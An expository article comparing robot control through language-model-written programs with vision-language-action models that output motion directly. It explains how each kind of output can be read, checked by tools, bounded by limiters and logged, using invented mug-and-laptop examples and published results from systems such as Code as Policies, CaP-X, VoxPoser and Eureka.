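# Robot control through code written by language models, and how far that code can be audited

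## Two ways a model can drive a robot: programs and direct actions

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to turn a request such as "put the mug in the sink" into motion. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used large neural networks to do this in two different ways.

In the first approach, a language model (a network trained on text and able to write software) writes a short program, and the robot runs it. The program calls ready-made functions, which roboticists call primitives, to do things such as find an object or move the gripper. This design is called code as policy, where a policy is any rule that picks a robot's next action. In the second approach, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and the instruction and outputs the motion directly as a stream of numbers, without writing a program.

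For decades, people have read programs, analysed them with software tools, restricted what they can do, and checked the logs after failures. Whether these methods work for a program that a model has just written to move a heavy robot arm depends a good deal on how much of the robot's behaviour the program determines.

### Between the instruction and the motor

Suppose a robot has to carry a mug to the sink. Perception uses the camera's pixels to work out, for example, that the mug is on the counter 60 centimetres ahead. The decision stage then chooses the robot's actions, which are to go to the mug, close the gripper and head for the sink. Motion planning finds a path for the arm that avoids obstacles such as the cupboard door. A low-level controller compares each joint's measured position with the position the path calls for and corrects the motor currents, often hundreds of times a second.

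Code as policy puts the model in the decision layer. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which gave the design its name, a model writes Python that gets positions from an object detector and passes them to control functions. In the simplest case, the model finishes its work before the program starts, and an ordinary Python interpreter then runs the code. But a program can also call the model while it runs. For example, a loop that pushes a red block to the right has to find out which block is now leftmost, so it calls the model to write code that does this. The generated code can also handle lower-level control. One of the paper's first examples sets the robot's velocity directly, in a loop that runs until a detector reports an apple.

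Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) objected in *RT-2* that language models in robotics mostly turned commands into primitives, while the controllers that executed them gained nothing from what the models had learned from the web. They instead trained a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) to output low-level actions, so that one network handles perception, decisions and much of motion planning.

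A model that outputs actions directly still needs a low-level controller. A typical action describes a small shift and turn of the robot's hand, and other software has to work out the joint movements that produce it. *ActionCodec2* (2026), which describes a scheme for encoding actions, includes a step that resamples the model's output to the controller's own rate, which is 20 commands a second on one benchmark, 15 on another and 5 on a third. In both designs, then, further software can sit between the model and the motors.

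Researchers use the term VLA in both a broad and a narrow sense. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, sort the field by eight kinds of model output, including code and "raw action" (commands a robot can execute directly). In their usage, Code as Policies is itself a VLA. Brohan and colleagues introduced the term in the narrower sense, which covers only models that output the actions themselves and so keeps the two designs separate. At a general level, both designs fit the same description. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, define code of this kind as an executable policy that maps observations to structured actions, and a VLA in the narrower sense also maps observations to actions, but through a few billion learned weights instead of a page of Python.

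Builders also mix the two levels. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence in which a separate high-level policy can supply short text subtasks that anyone can read, such as "open the fridge door". Ai and colleagues point out that this phrase does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle, so they add generated pictures of what the scene should look like a moment later, but the network still determines the grasp itself.

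### What a VLA puts out

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, and the early models represented robot motion as tokens too. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a small forerunner of RT-2, divides the range of each action dimension into 256 equal bins. An RT-1 action has eleven dimensions: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The model commands three actions a second. The researchers chose that rate to keep the robot from being much slower than people, who took two to four seconds to carry out the same instructions.

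RT-2 kept the 256 bins and used eight integers per action. In its announcement of the model, Google DeepMind (2023) printed an example: 1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217. The leading 1 is a flag for whether to stop or carry on. The next three numbers shift the hand along three axes, three more rotate it, and the last sets the gripper. (The research paper describes the same eight-part format and then prints an example with only seven numbers, the 217 having dropped off the end. It is an easy slip to miss in a string like that.)

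The string alone does not show what the 91 means in centimetres. If, for example, the bins ran from −10 to +10 centimetres, each would be about 0.8 millimetres wide, and bin 91 would stand for a shift of roughly 2.9 centimetres in the negative direction. If the range were half as wide, the same token would mean half the shift. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open-source model with seven numbers per action, sets the limits from its training data. The bins for each dimension span the 1st to the 99th percentile of the recorded actions, so that a few extreme movements do not stretch the scale. A reader therefore also needs those percentiles to convert the tokens into movements.

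When the prompt is a robot task, RT-2's decoding software lets the model choose only among valid action tokens. This guarantees that every output is a well-formed action, but the action may still drive the hand into a wall.

Later models emit a chunk, a short run of future actions, all at once. With plain binning, the chunks in *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), each with eight actions of seven numbers, take 56 tokens, and *FAST* (2025) puts the count for fast-moving robots in the hundreds per chunk. FAST compresses the chunk with a discrete cosine transform, a method also used in JPEG images, which describes the motion as a sum of slow and quick waves. This suits the model, but a token no longer has to correspond to one axis at one moment, so the output can't be decoded as simply as the RT-2 string.

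Many current VLAs skip tokens when they act. *ActionCache* (2026) divides the field into models that predict action tokens in sequence and models that generate continuous chunks, and calls the flow-based members of the continuous group a prominent class among recent VLAs. *π0* (2024), an ancestor of π0.7, is the reference design here. It starts from a chunk A of pure random noise, fifty actions long, and improves it in ten small steps:

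A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

Here o is the observation (camera images, instruction, joint angles) and v is the network's output, a direction in which to adjust every number in the chunk. After ten adjustments, the noise has become a smooth movement. The whole computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Because the starting noise is random, the same images and instruction can produce a somewhat different movement the next time.

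The robot then executes part of the chunk open-loop, without using new camera images. Robots running at 50 actions a second spend half a second executing 25 actions before the next inference, and those running at 20 a second spend 0.8 seconds executing 16. A hand moving at 0.4 metres per second travels 20 centimetres in half a second and 32 centimetres in 0.8 seconds.

The token route takes less compute to train but runs more slowly than the continuous route, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), so recent hybrids train on tokens and execute continuous motion. π0.7 is one such hybrid. Its predecessor, described in *π*0.6* (2025), also trains on both tokens and continuous motion, and it sends out joint angles and gripper commands 50 times a second. A mobile robot needs more numbers per action. In *RoboQuest* (2026), which runs π0.5 in simulation, each action has twelve numbers, covering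 the arm, gripper, base and torso.

The last column below is simple multiplication.

| Model | Output | Numbers per action | Actions per second | Numbers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Brohan and colleagues) | 256 bins | 11 | 3 | 33 |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters (Brohan and colleagues) | 256 bins | 8 | 1–3 | 8–24 |
| RT-2, 5 billion parameters | 256 bins | 8 | about 5 | about 40 |
| *OpenVLA* | 256 bins | 7 | about 6 | about 42 |
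| π0.5, mobile robot (*RoboQuest*) | continuous chunks | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| *π0*, two arms | continuous chunks | 14 | 50 | 700 |

### The mug program

Now the other design. Here is a small invented program of the kind a language model might write for "put the mug in the sink":

```python
mug = find("mug")
pick(mug)
while not near("sink"):
    move_toward("sink", speed=0.4)
place("sink")
```

The program queries the perception software for a mug, stores the result, and has the robot pick the mug up. It then enters a loop. While the robot is not near the sink, it moves some way toward it at 0.4 metres per second, and then the interpreter evaluates `near` again. When `near` returns true, the loop ends and the robot puts the mug down. Liang and colleagues print similar model-written loops, so this example does not make such programs look better than they are.

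The robot works in a room with people in it and a laptop on the counter. The site has two rules, also invented. The robot may move no faster than 0.25 metres per second near people, and it must never carry the mug over the laptop.

A reader who knows the rules will question the `0.4`. Whether it breaks the speed rule depends on whether somebody is nearby, and no line of the program checks for people. The program also doesn't mention the laptop. `move_toward` determines the path to the sink, but its code is defined elsewhere, so the program doesn't show whether that path crosses the laptop.

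Suppose a VLA does the same job in 20 seconds, at 5 actions a second and 7 numbers per action. It outputs 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 numbers. This low count assumes an arm that can reach both the mug and the sink without driving. At 15 actions a second the count is 2,100, and a two-arm robot running π0 at full rate would output 14,000.

Besides being shorter, the five-line program is complete before the robot moves. The VLA computes its 700 numbers in chunks, each from the latest camera images, so halfway through the task the numbers for the second half don't exist yet. Someone who wants to check a VLA's output in advance can look only at the next chunk, perhaps a second of motion, or at a simulated run, which forecasts what the model will do.

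The five-line program also produces numbers, however, so comparing its five lines with the 700 numbers is misleading. When `move_toward` runs, a planner and a controller turn it into a long series of joint positions, quite possibly more than 700 of them. Code as policy adds a layer of text above these numbers. How closely the text controls them is a separate question, and the language model that wrote the program may have misjudged it.

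### Four things "auditable" can mean

Supporters of generated programs often call them auditable, a word that can refer to any of four properties. A system can have one of these properties without another, so it is useful to distinguish them.

The most familiar advantage of a program is that a person can read it. Someone with a little programming experience can read the mug program in half a minute and describe the order of events. Few people could do that with 700 displacements. But readers rely heavily on names and can misread the program as a result. `near`, for example, might mean within five centimetres or within a metre. Liang and colleagues observed that their model used only an undocumented function's name to work out what it returned, and a human reviewer in a hurry does much the same.

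A tool can also do the checking, given a rule precise enough for a machine to apply. For the mug program this could be as simple as comparing every `speed` value with 0.25. Numbers are no obstacle to a tool, and here a VLA's output is less opaque than it looks to a person. Once the tokens are back in metres, the commanded speed of the hand at 5 actions a second is

5 · √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

so any single step longer than 5 centimetres exceeds 0.25 metres per second. A few lines of code would catch it. The laptop rule is harder in both designs, because the tool has to know where the laptop is, where the mug is at each moment, and for the program also which path `move_toward` will take.

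Commands can also be confined at a boundary. A speed limiter between the model and the motors can cap every command at 0.25 metres per second regardless of where the command came from or why, so nobody has to understand the program or the network. Every command must pass through the limiter, and the limiter must have whatever facts its rule mentions. If the rule sets a lower speed near people, a limiter that cannot detect them must either hold the robot to 0.25 metres per second all the time or risk allowing 0.4 metres per second when someone is nearby.

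Finally, suppose the mug tips over, coffee spills into the laptop, and an investigator wants to reconstruct what happened. For a generated program, the investigator needs the exact text that ran, the versions of the primitives, and an execution trace, which is the time-ordered record of calls, returned values and robot states. With these, the investigator may be able to establish that `find` returned the right mug and that `move_toward` took the short way across the counter. A VLA can also leave a thorough record, consisting of the images, the instruction, the model's weights and every chunk it emitted. For a model like π0, the record should include the random noise from which each chunk was generated, because without it a rerun on the same images may produce a different movement from the one that spilled the coffee.

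## How a language model writes and runs a robot program

In 2022, a language model usually wrote a whole robot program at once from a prompt, and the robot then ran it. By 2026, some researchers had put the model in an agentic loop, where it receives the results of each run before writing the next program. An auditor can't read all the code from such a loop in advance, because part of it is written only after the robot has moved.

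### The prompt as an unfinished file

For Code as Policies, Liang and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and did no robot training. Codex continues whatever text it receives, so they wrote their prompts as unfinished Python files, which it would complete with plausible code.

Such a file opens with hints. These are mostly import statements, the lines in which a Python program lists the outside functions it will use, and they show the model which primitives exist. Next come worked examples. Each pairs an instruction, in the form of a comment (a line that starts with `#` and that Python ignores), with code that carries it out. The new instruction stands at the end as one more comment, and the model fills in the code below it. An invented prompt for the mug program could look like this:

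```python
from robot import find, pick, place, near, move_toward

# bring the spoon to the table.
spoon = find("spoon")
pick(spoon)
while not near("table"):
    move_toward("table", speed=0.4)
place("table")

# put the mug in the sink.
```

The model would very likely continue with the five lines of the mug program and copy the `0.4` from the spoon example. Anyone who wants to know where that speed came from has to look in the prompt. When the model writes wrong code, Liang and colleagues advise prompt writers to look first for bugs in the examples nearest to the instruction. The prompt also shows that the model had no way of knowing the site's two rules, because neither is in it.

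An operator can keep a session's earlier instructions and programs in the prompt, which lets the model handle instructions such as "undo the last action". A reader can understand the program it writes in response only by also reading the earlier exchange.

The model can also write control flow that no example contained. In one case the instruction was to keep moving a red block to the right, 5 centimetres at a time, for as long as it lay to the left of a blue bowl. The prompt had no loops in it, and the model wrote one. With simpler names and notation, it looks like this:

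```python
while position("red block").x < position("blue bowl").x:
    goal = position("red block").shifted(x=0.05)
    put("red block", goal)
```

`position` returns an object's place on the table, and `.x` gives the left-right coordinate. Python gets both positions again before every pass. Nothing in the three lines limits the number of passes, so the robot would continue for as long as the detector reported the block to the left of the bowl.

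Code also helps with geometry, since Python does the arithmetic. Liang and colleagues asked a language model 51 spatial questions, such as which block is closest to a bowl. It got 35% right when it answered directly, 58% when it wrote a chain of thought first, and 98% when it wrote code for Python to evaluate.

### Functions that nobody has written yet

When a generated program calls a function that does not exist, Liang and colleagues have the model write that function. Their software parses the program into a syntax tree (a data structure that lays out the grammar of the code) and looks for calls to undefined functions. For each one, it prompts the model again, this time with examples of how to write functions. It then searches the new function for missing functions too. This search is depth-first, so it follows one chain of missing functions to the end before starting the next.

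One of their instructions asks for the blocks that have an area above 0.2 and lie to the left of the red bowl. The model's code calls `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th`, which nobody had written. The model writes it, and the new function calls `get_obj_bbox_area`, which doesn't exist either. So the model writes that as well (the variables have plainer names here):

```python
def get_obj_bbox_area(name):
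    left, bottom, right, top = get_obj_bbox_xyxy(name)
    return (right - left) * (top - bottom)
```

It calls only one function, which the researchers supplied, and the chain ends there. Two levels below the top, "area" is defined as the area of an upright rectangle around the block, so a thin stick lying diagonally counts as large. A reader who stops at the top level will assume that "area" means the area of the block itself.

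Splitting the work up like this improved the code. On 37 robotics problems graded with hand-written tests, the largest Codex model passed 81% when it had to write everything in one piece and 95% when it could leave some functions to write later. A smaller Codex model improved only from 54% to 57%.

Once all the functions exist, the software checks the program's text for a few forbidden constructs and passes it to `exec`, Python's command for running a string as code. It also passes a table of the functions the program may call and a second, initially empty table that stores the variables and functions the program creates. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, so the same prompt should produce the same program.

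In a simulated tabletop setting with coloured blocks and bowls, this method completed 97% of multi-step tasks when the prompt had covered the type of instruction and the objects, and 80% when both were new. For tasks that needed exact placement, such as arranging blocks in a diagonal line, it completed 89% and 62%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell beforehand whether a given program will be correct. They also tried having a model repair faulty code, but left this step out because the repairs were unreliable and sometimes changed what a function did. If a program failed, a person had to improve the prompt.

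### Assertions, and a person who reads the code

Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, start from a similar prompt, with import statements for the robot's actions, a list of the objects in the room and three example programs. What they add is a way for the program to notice that something has gone wrong. Before an action, the plan can contain an assertion, a condition that ought to hold at that point, together with a recovery step in case it does not. In their notation, the last line of the mug program might become:

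```
assert('mug' in 'hands')
    else: pick('mug')
place('sink')
```

If the mug slipped out on the way, the robot picks it up again before continuing. A reviewer can see both the check and the response to a failed check before the robot moves. Python has no `else` for assertions, so the plan needs its own interpreter.

The check is less exact than it looks in the code. In the simulated household where Singh and colleagues ran most of their tests, the software retrieves the simulator's record of the object and asks a language model whether the assertion is true, and the model can be wrong. The researchers left assertions out of their tests on a physical arm because of the uncertainty of the real world, even though that is where the robot is most likely to drop an object.

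The measured benefit of assertions is modest. When GPT-3 wrote the plans from examples with explanatory comments, the success rate over ten household tasks was 34% with assertions in the examples and 28% without them, but results varied between runs by about as much as that difference. When the examples had no comments, adding assertions raised success from 18% to 30%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

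*ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's four-step procedure, in which a person checks the code. First, an engineer writes a library of high-level functions with descriptive names, each of which calls the robot's underlying software. A prompt then lists these functions, the goal and any constraints. ChatGPT writes a program, and the user evaluates it by reading it or running it in a simulator, then explains in ordinary language what needs to change. This can take many rounds, and the code goes onto the robot only when the user is satisfied.

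Their example of a robot making an omelette shows the errors such a user has to look for. ChatGPT's program begins by storing the positions of the fridge, bowl, pan, stove and oil. Later the robot picks up the pan and, according to the comment in the code, puts it on the stove. It then fetches the oil and goes to the pan's stored position to pour it. Unless the pan was on the stove to begin with, the robot pours the oil where the pan used to be. Some movement calls pass coordinates and others pass an object's name. This confusion comes from the prompt, which names the function's parameter `object_name` but describes it as coordinates. The last two lines turn on the stove and print "Enjoy your omelette!", so the program ends before the eggs have cooked.

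A programmer can find all of this by reading the code. But Vemprala and colleagues also want the system to serve users who may have no technical background, and those users would have to rely on a simulator detailed enough to show oil missing a pan.

### The loop in CaP-X

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which a model revises its code after the robot has moved, rather than before. The model works on a robot task in turns. In each turn, it receives observations and writes a Python program, which an executor runs to the end. The program may call many primitives, and each primitive may take many control steps. Printed output and error messages then go back to the model, which either writes another program or declares the task finished. The scene isn't reset between turns, so if the first program knocks a cube over, the second has to deal with the fallen cube.

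The researchers compared four versions of the loop, labeled M1 to M4. In the table, "high-level" primitives are ready-made functions for tasks such as choosing a grasp, and "low-level" primitives are the parts engineers use to build such functions.

| Tier | Primitives | What the model receives after each run |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | high-level | printed output and errors |
| M2 | high-level | printed output and errors, current camera image |
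| M3 | high-level | printed output and errors, text description of what changed |
| M4 | low-level, with usage examples | printed output and errors, text description of what changed |

In M1 the model cannot see the scene, so it adds print statements to its programs to find out, for example, where the detector located a cube or whether one cube now sits higher than another. These statements also give an auditor a record of the quantities the model relied on. Across seven tasks, with 100 trials per task, most models did better with M1 than with a single attempt.

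M2, which adds a camera image, did worse than M1. Fu and colleagues suspect that models have trouble combining code with pictures of physical work because they rarely train on the two together, but they did not test this separately. The newest models in the comparison date from late 2025, so later ones may handle images better.

Putting a second model between the camera images and the model that writes the program solved the problem. In M3 and M4, a vision-language model turns the images into text. In the first turn it describes the scene with the task in mind. After that it compares the latest image with the previous one, reports what has changed and judges whether the task is complete. With this text, success rose well above both M1 and M2. The text also helps with an audit, because anyone can read it and compare it with the images, which nobody could do if the model that writes the program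 took in the pixels directly. But the text can also introduce mistakes, and the model that writes the next program has only the text to work from.

In one simulated example of this loop, a model had to pick up a red cube. Its first program carried out the grasp, but the cube stayed on the table. In the next turn the model wrote a program that found the cube again, estimated its height and counted it as lifted if it was more than 15 centimetres up. Otherwise the program opened the gripper, moved the arm out of the way, took a new picture, planned a new grasp and tried again. The model chose the 15-centimetre threshold itself, based on a guess, written in a code comment, that the table was at a height of about zero and the cube was about 5 centimetres tall.

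Fu and colleagues built their strongest system, CaP-Agent0, by combining the M4 loop with a skill library and parallel drafting. In every turn, the system collects nine candidate programs, either all from Gemini 3 Pro or three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The temperature varies between 0.1 and 0.9 to make the candidates differ. Another model call merges the nine into a single program, and only that program runs. The prompt for the merge says to assume that none of the candidates is fully correct. From the second turn on, each candidate also includes a vote on whether to continue or stop, and the merging model receives the vote count.

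The merged programs tend to include code for handling failures that have not yet occurred. In a task that involved restacking cubes, a single draft requested a grasp position and used it without checking it. The position was close to the robot's base, and the attempt failed. The model then added a check for grasps near the base, which covers only the failure that had just occurred. A merged program for the same task had a fallback for failed grasp planning from the start. Merging also reduced the average number of turns, which puts more of the robot's behaviour into the first program, where a reviewer can read it before it runs.

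The three-model version succeeded in at least 97% of trials at lifting a cube, stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. It managed 89% at restacking, 74% at lifting an object with two arms and 20% at handing one over, and it never got a peg into its hole. Some trials failed because the model wrongly concluded that it had finished. When the researchers prompted the model to distrust its logs and count missing evidence as failure, average success fell slightly, from 68% to 65%.

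### What exists before the robot moves

With Code as Policies, ProgPrompt and ChatGPT for Robotics, a reviewer can read the program before anyone switches the robot on. Some Code as Policies programs call the model again while they run, and the reviewer can't read that new code in advance but can see the line where it will come in.

In the CaP-X loop, the reviewer can read only the first program in advance. Suppose the loop runs the mug program, and the gripper closes beside the mug and pushes it 10 centimetres toward the laptop. The arm then moves to the sink empty and opens its gripper. Python reports no error. The vision model writes that the mug is still on the counter, and the language model writes a second program, perhaps with a lower grasp and a higher speed, which the reviewer has not approved.

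A reviewer also can't judge the second program by its text alone. The executor keeps its state between turns, like a Python session that stays open, so the variable `mug` still holds what `find` returned before the mug moved. If the second program starts with `pick(mug)`, the arm may reach for the old spot, whereas starting with `mug = find("mug")` makes the robot look again. Both are valid Python, and only a reader who knows what happened in the first run can tell that the difference matters. A record of the second program therefore has to include the first program, its output and the description of the scene between the two runs. CaP-Agent0 samples its candidate programs at random, so a rerun may not reproduce an unsaved program.

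Some of the system does stay fixed. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software agents, separates what the builders provide, such as tools, sandboxes and permission limits, from the code that an agent writes, runs and revises as it works. In CaP-X, the builders provide the primitives, the executor and the prompts, and an auditor can examine all of these before the first turn.

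Each program that the model adds during the task is complete before it runs, and the next one can't start until it ends. Each can therefore be checked before it runs, and it usually covers far more behaviour than the half second of motion in a chunk from a fast VLA. Software can repeat a static check on every new program. A person would have to read each one, and the program that retried the grasp on the red cube is about a hundred lines long.

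## What a program leaves to detectors, optimisers and learned skills

A reader who has every line of a generated program, including the functions the model added for itself, will soon reach a call such as `find("mug")`, which runs a neural network whose workings the code doesn't show. How much of the robot's behaviour is determined by such calls depends on the design. The mug program at least fixes the order of the steps. Other generated programs only describe what a good motion would be like and leave an optimiser or a trained network to produce it.

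### The networks behind `find`

In *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a call like `find("mug")` runs three networks in turn. A detector draws a box around the part of the camera image that matches the name, a second network marks the object's pixels inside the box, and a third follows those pixels from frame to frame. Depth cameras then supply the positions in space. Perception functions in CaP-X, an environment built by Fu and colleagues, also call large vision models, which run as separate services. If an operator replaced one of these models, the robot might pick up a different object even though the program had not changed.

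Suppose a program has to locate the mug, the sink and the laptop, and each detection is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

of runs. About one run in seven then starts with something in the wrong place, however correct the code. A proof about the program doesn't change this figure, because the proof has to assume that the detections are right. In practice the errors may not be independent. Glare from a window can spoil all three detections at once, in which case the bad runs overlap and the result lies somewhere between 86% and 95%.

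Loops add more chances for error. If the mug program evaluates `near("sink")` twenty times on the way, and each answer is right 99% of the time, all twenty are right in only 82% of runs (again assuming independence). A false "not yet" sends the robot through the loop again, while a false "yes" makes it put the mug down before it reaches the sink. A single accuracy figure for `near` would not distinguish these errors.

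Fu and colleagues worked in simulation, so they could separate faults in the code from faults in perception. In one version of their tests, the program got object positions directly from the simulator. In another, it had the same ready-made functions but relied on vision models and camera images. Average success was higher with the true positions, and the failures that remained could not have come from a detector.

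Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, also wrote programs as a human standard for the models. They debugged their scripts until these succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. The scripts may have caused some of the remaining failures, but more than one trial in nine still failed even though good programmers had time to test their code.

### Costs instead of movements

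A call such as `move_toward("sink")` does not show the route the robot will take. In VoxPoser, the generated code shapes the route indirectly by marking places that should attract or repel the robot, and a planner then finds a path.

GPT-4 first splits the instruction into sub-tasks, such as grasping a drawer handle and then pulling the drawer open. For each sub-task, it writes Python that calls the detector and fills in three-dimensional maps of the workspace. Each map is a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, called voxels. High values attract the robot's hand in the affordance map and repel it in the avoidance map. Other maps set the hand's rotation, its speed and whether the gripper is open. Further software smooths the affordance and avoidance maps so that each marked cell also affects its neighbours.

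For each sub-task ℓ, Huang and colleagues state the problem as follows:

minimise F_task(T, ℓ) + F_control(τ), subject to C(T)

Here τ is the robot's trajectory, and T is the way the whole scene changes, robot included. F_control is the price of the movement itself, for instance in effort or time. C stands for what the robot and the scene can physically do. F_task measures how poorly the motion fits the instruction, which nobody can calculate directly from a sentence. VoxPoser approximates it with the maps:

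F_task = −[V(p₁) + V(p₂) + … + V(pₙ)]

V(p) is the map value at cell p, and p₁ to pₙ are the cells that the hand (or an object the robot is pushing) passes through. A path through attractive cells has a high total, which the minus sign turns into a low cost.

A small invented case shows how such a cost decides a route. The short way to the sink crosses 4 cells, 2 of them beside the laptop. The long way crosses 7 cells, none of them beside it. Let the cost be

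cost = cells + w × cells beside the laptop

With w = 1, the short route totals 4 + 2 = 6 and the long one 7, so the robot passes the laptop. With w = 2, the short route totals 8, so the robot takes the long route. The robot's choice changes at w = 1.5.

A reviewer might therefore approve any program with w = 2. But if somebody leaves a chair in the way, the long route grows to 9 cells and the robot carries the mug over the laptop again. The weight only penalises this, although the site's rule was that it must never happen.

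Code for the laptop in VoxPoser's style could look like this (the function names come from the paper, the rest is invented):

```python
def avoid_laptop():
    grid = get_empty_avoidance_map()
    laptop = detect("laptop")[0]
    set_voxel_by_radius(grid, laptop["center"], radius_cm=20, value=1)
    return grid
```

In one respect this function is easier to audit than the mug program, which never mentions the laptop. A reader can also spot a mistake in the function, which marks a ball with a radius of 20 centimetres. A mug that travels 40 centimetres above the laptop stays outside the ball but still breaks the rule.

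The code does not show how strongly the robot will avoid the ball. The planning software normalises both maps, gives the affordance map a weight of 2 and the avoidance map a weight of 1, and adds them up. Because of the normalisation, changing `value=1` to `value=100` may well have no effect if the laptop is the only thing on the avoidance map, although a reader would take it for a much stronger prohibition. (Huang and colleagues write that the cost is the negative of this weighted sum. Taken literally, this would make the robot seek out what it should avoid, so the software presumably flips the sign of the avoidance map.) The paper also describes the search in two different ways. In the description of the method, the planner samples random trajectories and scores them, while in the section on implementation it uses greedy search, which builds a path by taking the best next step each time.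 These two methods can return different routes from the same maps.

The planner makes a new path five times a second, and the robot moves only to the first point of each. The generated code stays the same during a sub-task, but the software runs it again on new camera images, so the maps change as objects move. The planner scores only the path of the hand, so it would not penalise a movement that swept the elbow across the laptop.

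Handing the route to a planner improved the robot's performance. On five real-world tasks with ten trials each, VoxPoser succeeded in 88% of trials, and in 70% when the researchers pushed the robot or moved objects. A version of Code as Policies with simple movement primitives succeeded in 24% of trials without these disturbances and in none with them.

Two of the simulated tasks resemble the site's rules. In the first, the robot had to move at a set speed near a certain object. VoxPoser succeeded in 100% of runs with values that its prompts could contain and 95% with new ones, while the version with primitives succeeded in 10% and 0%. In the second, the robot had to keep a minimum distance from an object, and the corresponding rates were 85% and 90% for VoxPoser and 15% and 20% for the version with primitives. A 90% success rate is poor for a rule containing "never", but it is far higher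 than the rate for the version with primitives, whose individual movements a person could read in the program.

VoxPoser adds another learned part for tasks with difficult contact. Its first attempts at opening a simulated door succeeded 6.7% of the time. Success rose to 88% after less than three minutes of practice, in which a small network learned how the door responds to the hand. Someone who read only the generated code could not tell why the success rate had changed.

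### Constraints on points

In *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), five of the six VoxPoser researchers replaced the maps with constraints. A vision model proposes keypoints on the objects in view, such as the handle and spout of a teapot, and the software marks them with numbers on the image. GPT-4o receives the numbered image and writes a Python function f for each constraint. The function takes the keypoints' positions, k, and returns a single number, and the constraint holds when f(k) ≤ 0. Sub-goal constraints, such as the spout being above the cup, must hold at the end of a stage, while path constraints, such as the teapot staying upright, must hold throughout it.

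The laptop rule fits this form well. If point 0 lies on the mug and point 1 on the laptop, a path constraint could be:

```python
def clear_of_laptop(k):
    dx = k[0][0] - k[1][0]
    dy = k[0][1] - k[1][1]
    return 0.30 - (dx**2 + dy**2) ** 0.5
```

The result is zero or below only when the mug is at least 30 centimetres from the laptop horizontally, whatever its height. Every solution to the mathematical problem must meet this condition, so none can bring the mug closer to avoid a longer detour, as was possible in the example with w.

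But the condition applies to the points, and the robot has to know where they are. A tracker estimates their positions 20 times a second. A solver plans about 10 times a second, assuming that points on a held object move rigidly with the hand and all other points stay still for the next tenth of a second. If point 1 is on a notebook beside the laptop, the function will keep the mug away from the notebook. The controller also checks the path constraints while the robot moves and returns to an earlier stage when one fails, but the mug may already be over the laptop by then.

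Over seven real tasks with ten trials each, the system succeeded in 44% of trials with generated constraints and in 69% with constraints that people had annotated by hand. Better constraints could therefore raise the success rate, but even with the hand-annotated ones the system failed in 22 of 70 trials. Huang and colleagues inspected the failures and traced the largest share to the point tracker, which often lost points when something blocked the camera's view. Missing keypoints and references to the wrong keypoint also caused many failures, while the solver caused relatively few. The researchers could trace failures to individual parts because each part passes inspectable output to the next, which is an advantage over a single network.

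### Rewards

A generated program can also describe a motion by its results. A reward function gives a number for how good a situation is, and an optimiser looks for actions that collect as much reward as possible. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, have GPT-4 describe the desired motion in a fixed template and then turn the description into calls that set up a reward of this form:

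R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is the action. Each rᵢ measures one departure from what the user wants, such as the difference between the robot's height and a target height ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns the departure into a size that is never negative, and wᵢ is its weight. The reward is highest when every departure is zero.

For the mug, the code might be:

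```python
reset_reward()
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "mug")
set_l2_distance_reward("mug", "sink")
execute_plan(4)
```

The program rewards the robot for having its palm close to the mug and the mug close to the sink, and gives it four seconds. It does not list the steps the robot will take. It also does not require the hand to grasp the mug, so the optimiser may have the robot push the mug along the counter, even if it hits the laptop, because that earns the reward sooner. The researchers supply default weights, which do not appear in these lines of code.

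A reader can still find omissions in the code. When Yu and colleagues left out the template step, the model often wrote a reward for an open drawer but none for moving the hand to the handle. However, the reader can't see the motion itself in the code. In simulation, the optimiser found fast manoeuvres that real robots cannot perform. One of the prompts had told the model to assume the robot was "capable of doing anything". For the real arm, the researchers added a term that penalises hand speeds above 0.3, presumably metres per second. This again discourages higher speeds without preventing them, and the penalty starts above the site's limit of 0.25.

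As with VoxPoser, the looser description worked better. The system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, while a version of Code as Policies with a fixed set of primitives handled 50%.

Yu and colleagues' optimiser replans as the robot moves. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses generated rewards to train a neural network, which then controls the robot by itself. GPT-4 reads the source code of a simulated environment and writes 16 reward functions. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) produces a policy from each function that runs, and a separate task score ranks the results. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, with figures on how each of its parts changed during training, and writes 16 more. The search stops after five rounds. The rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Later work on such rewards includes *Reward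 Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025).

The finished robot runs a set of trained weights. The readable code is the reward function, which is used only during training. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can lead to very different performance when only the training settings change.

Reward code can also mislead a careful reader. One printed example rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target orientation. Its last part, with shorter names, amounts to this:

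```python
penalty = exp(-5.0 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0
total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * penalty
```

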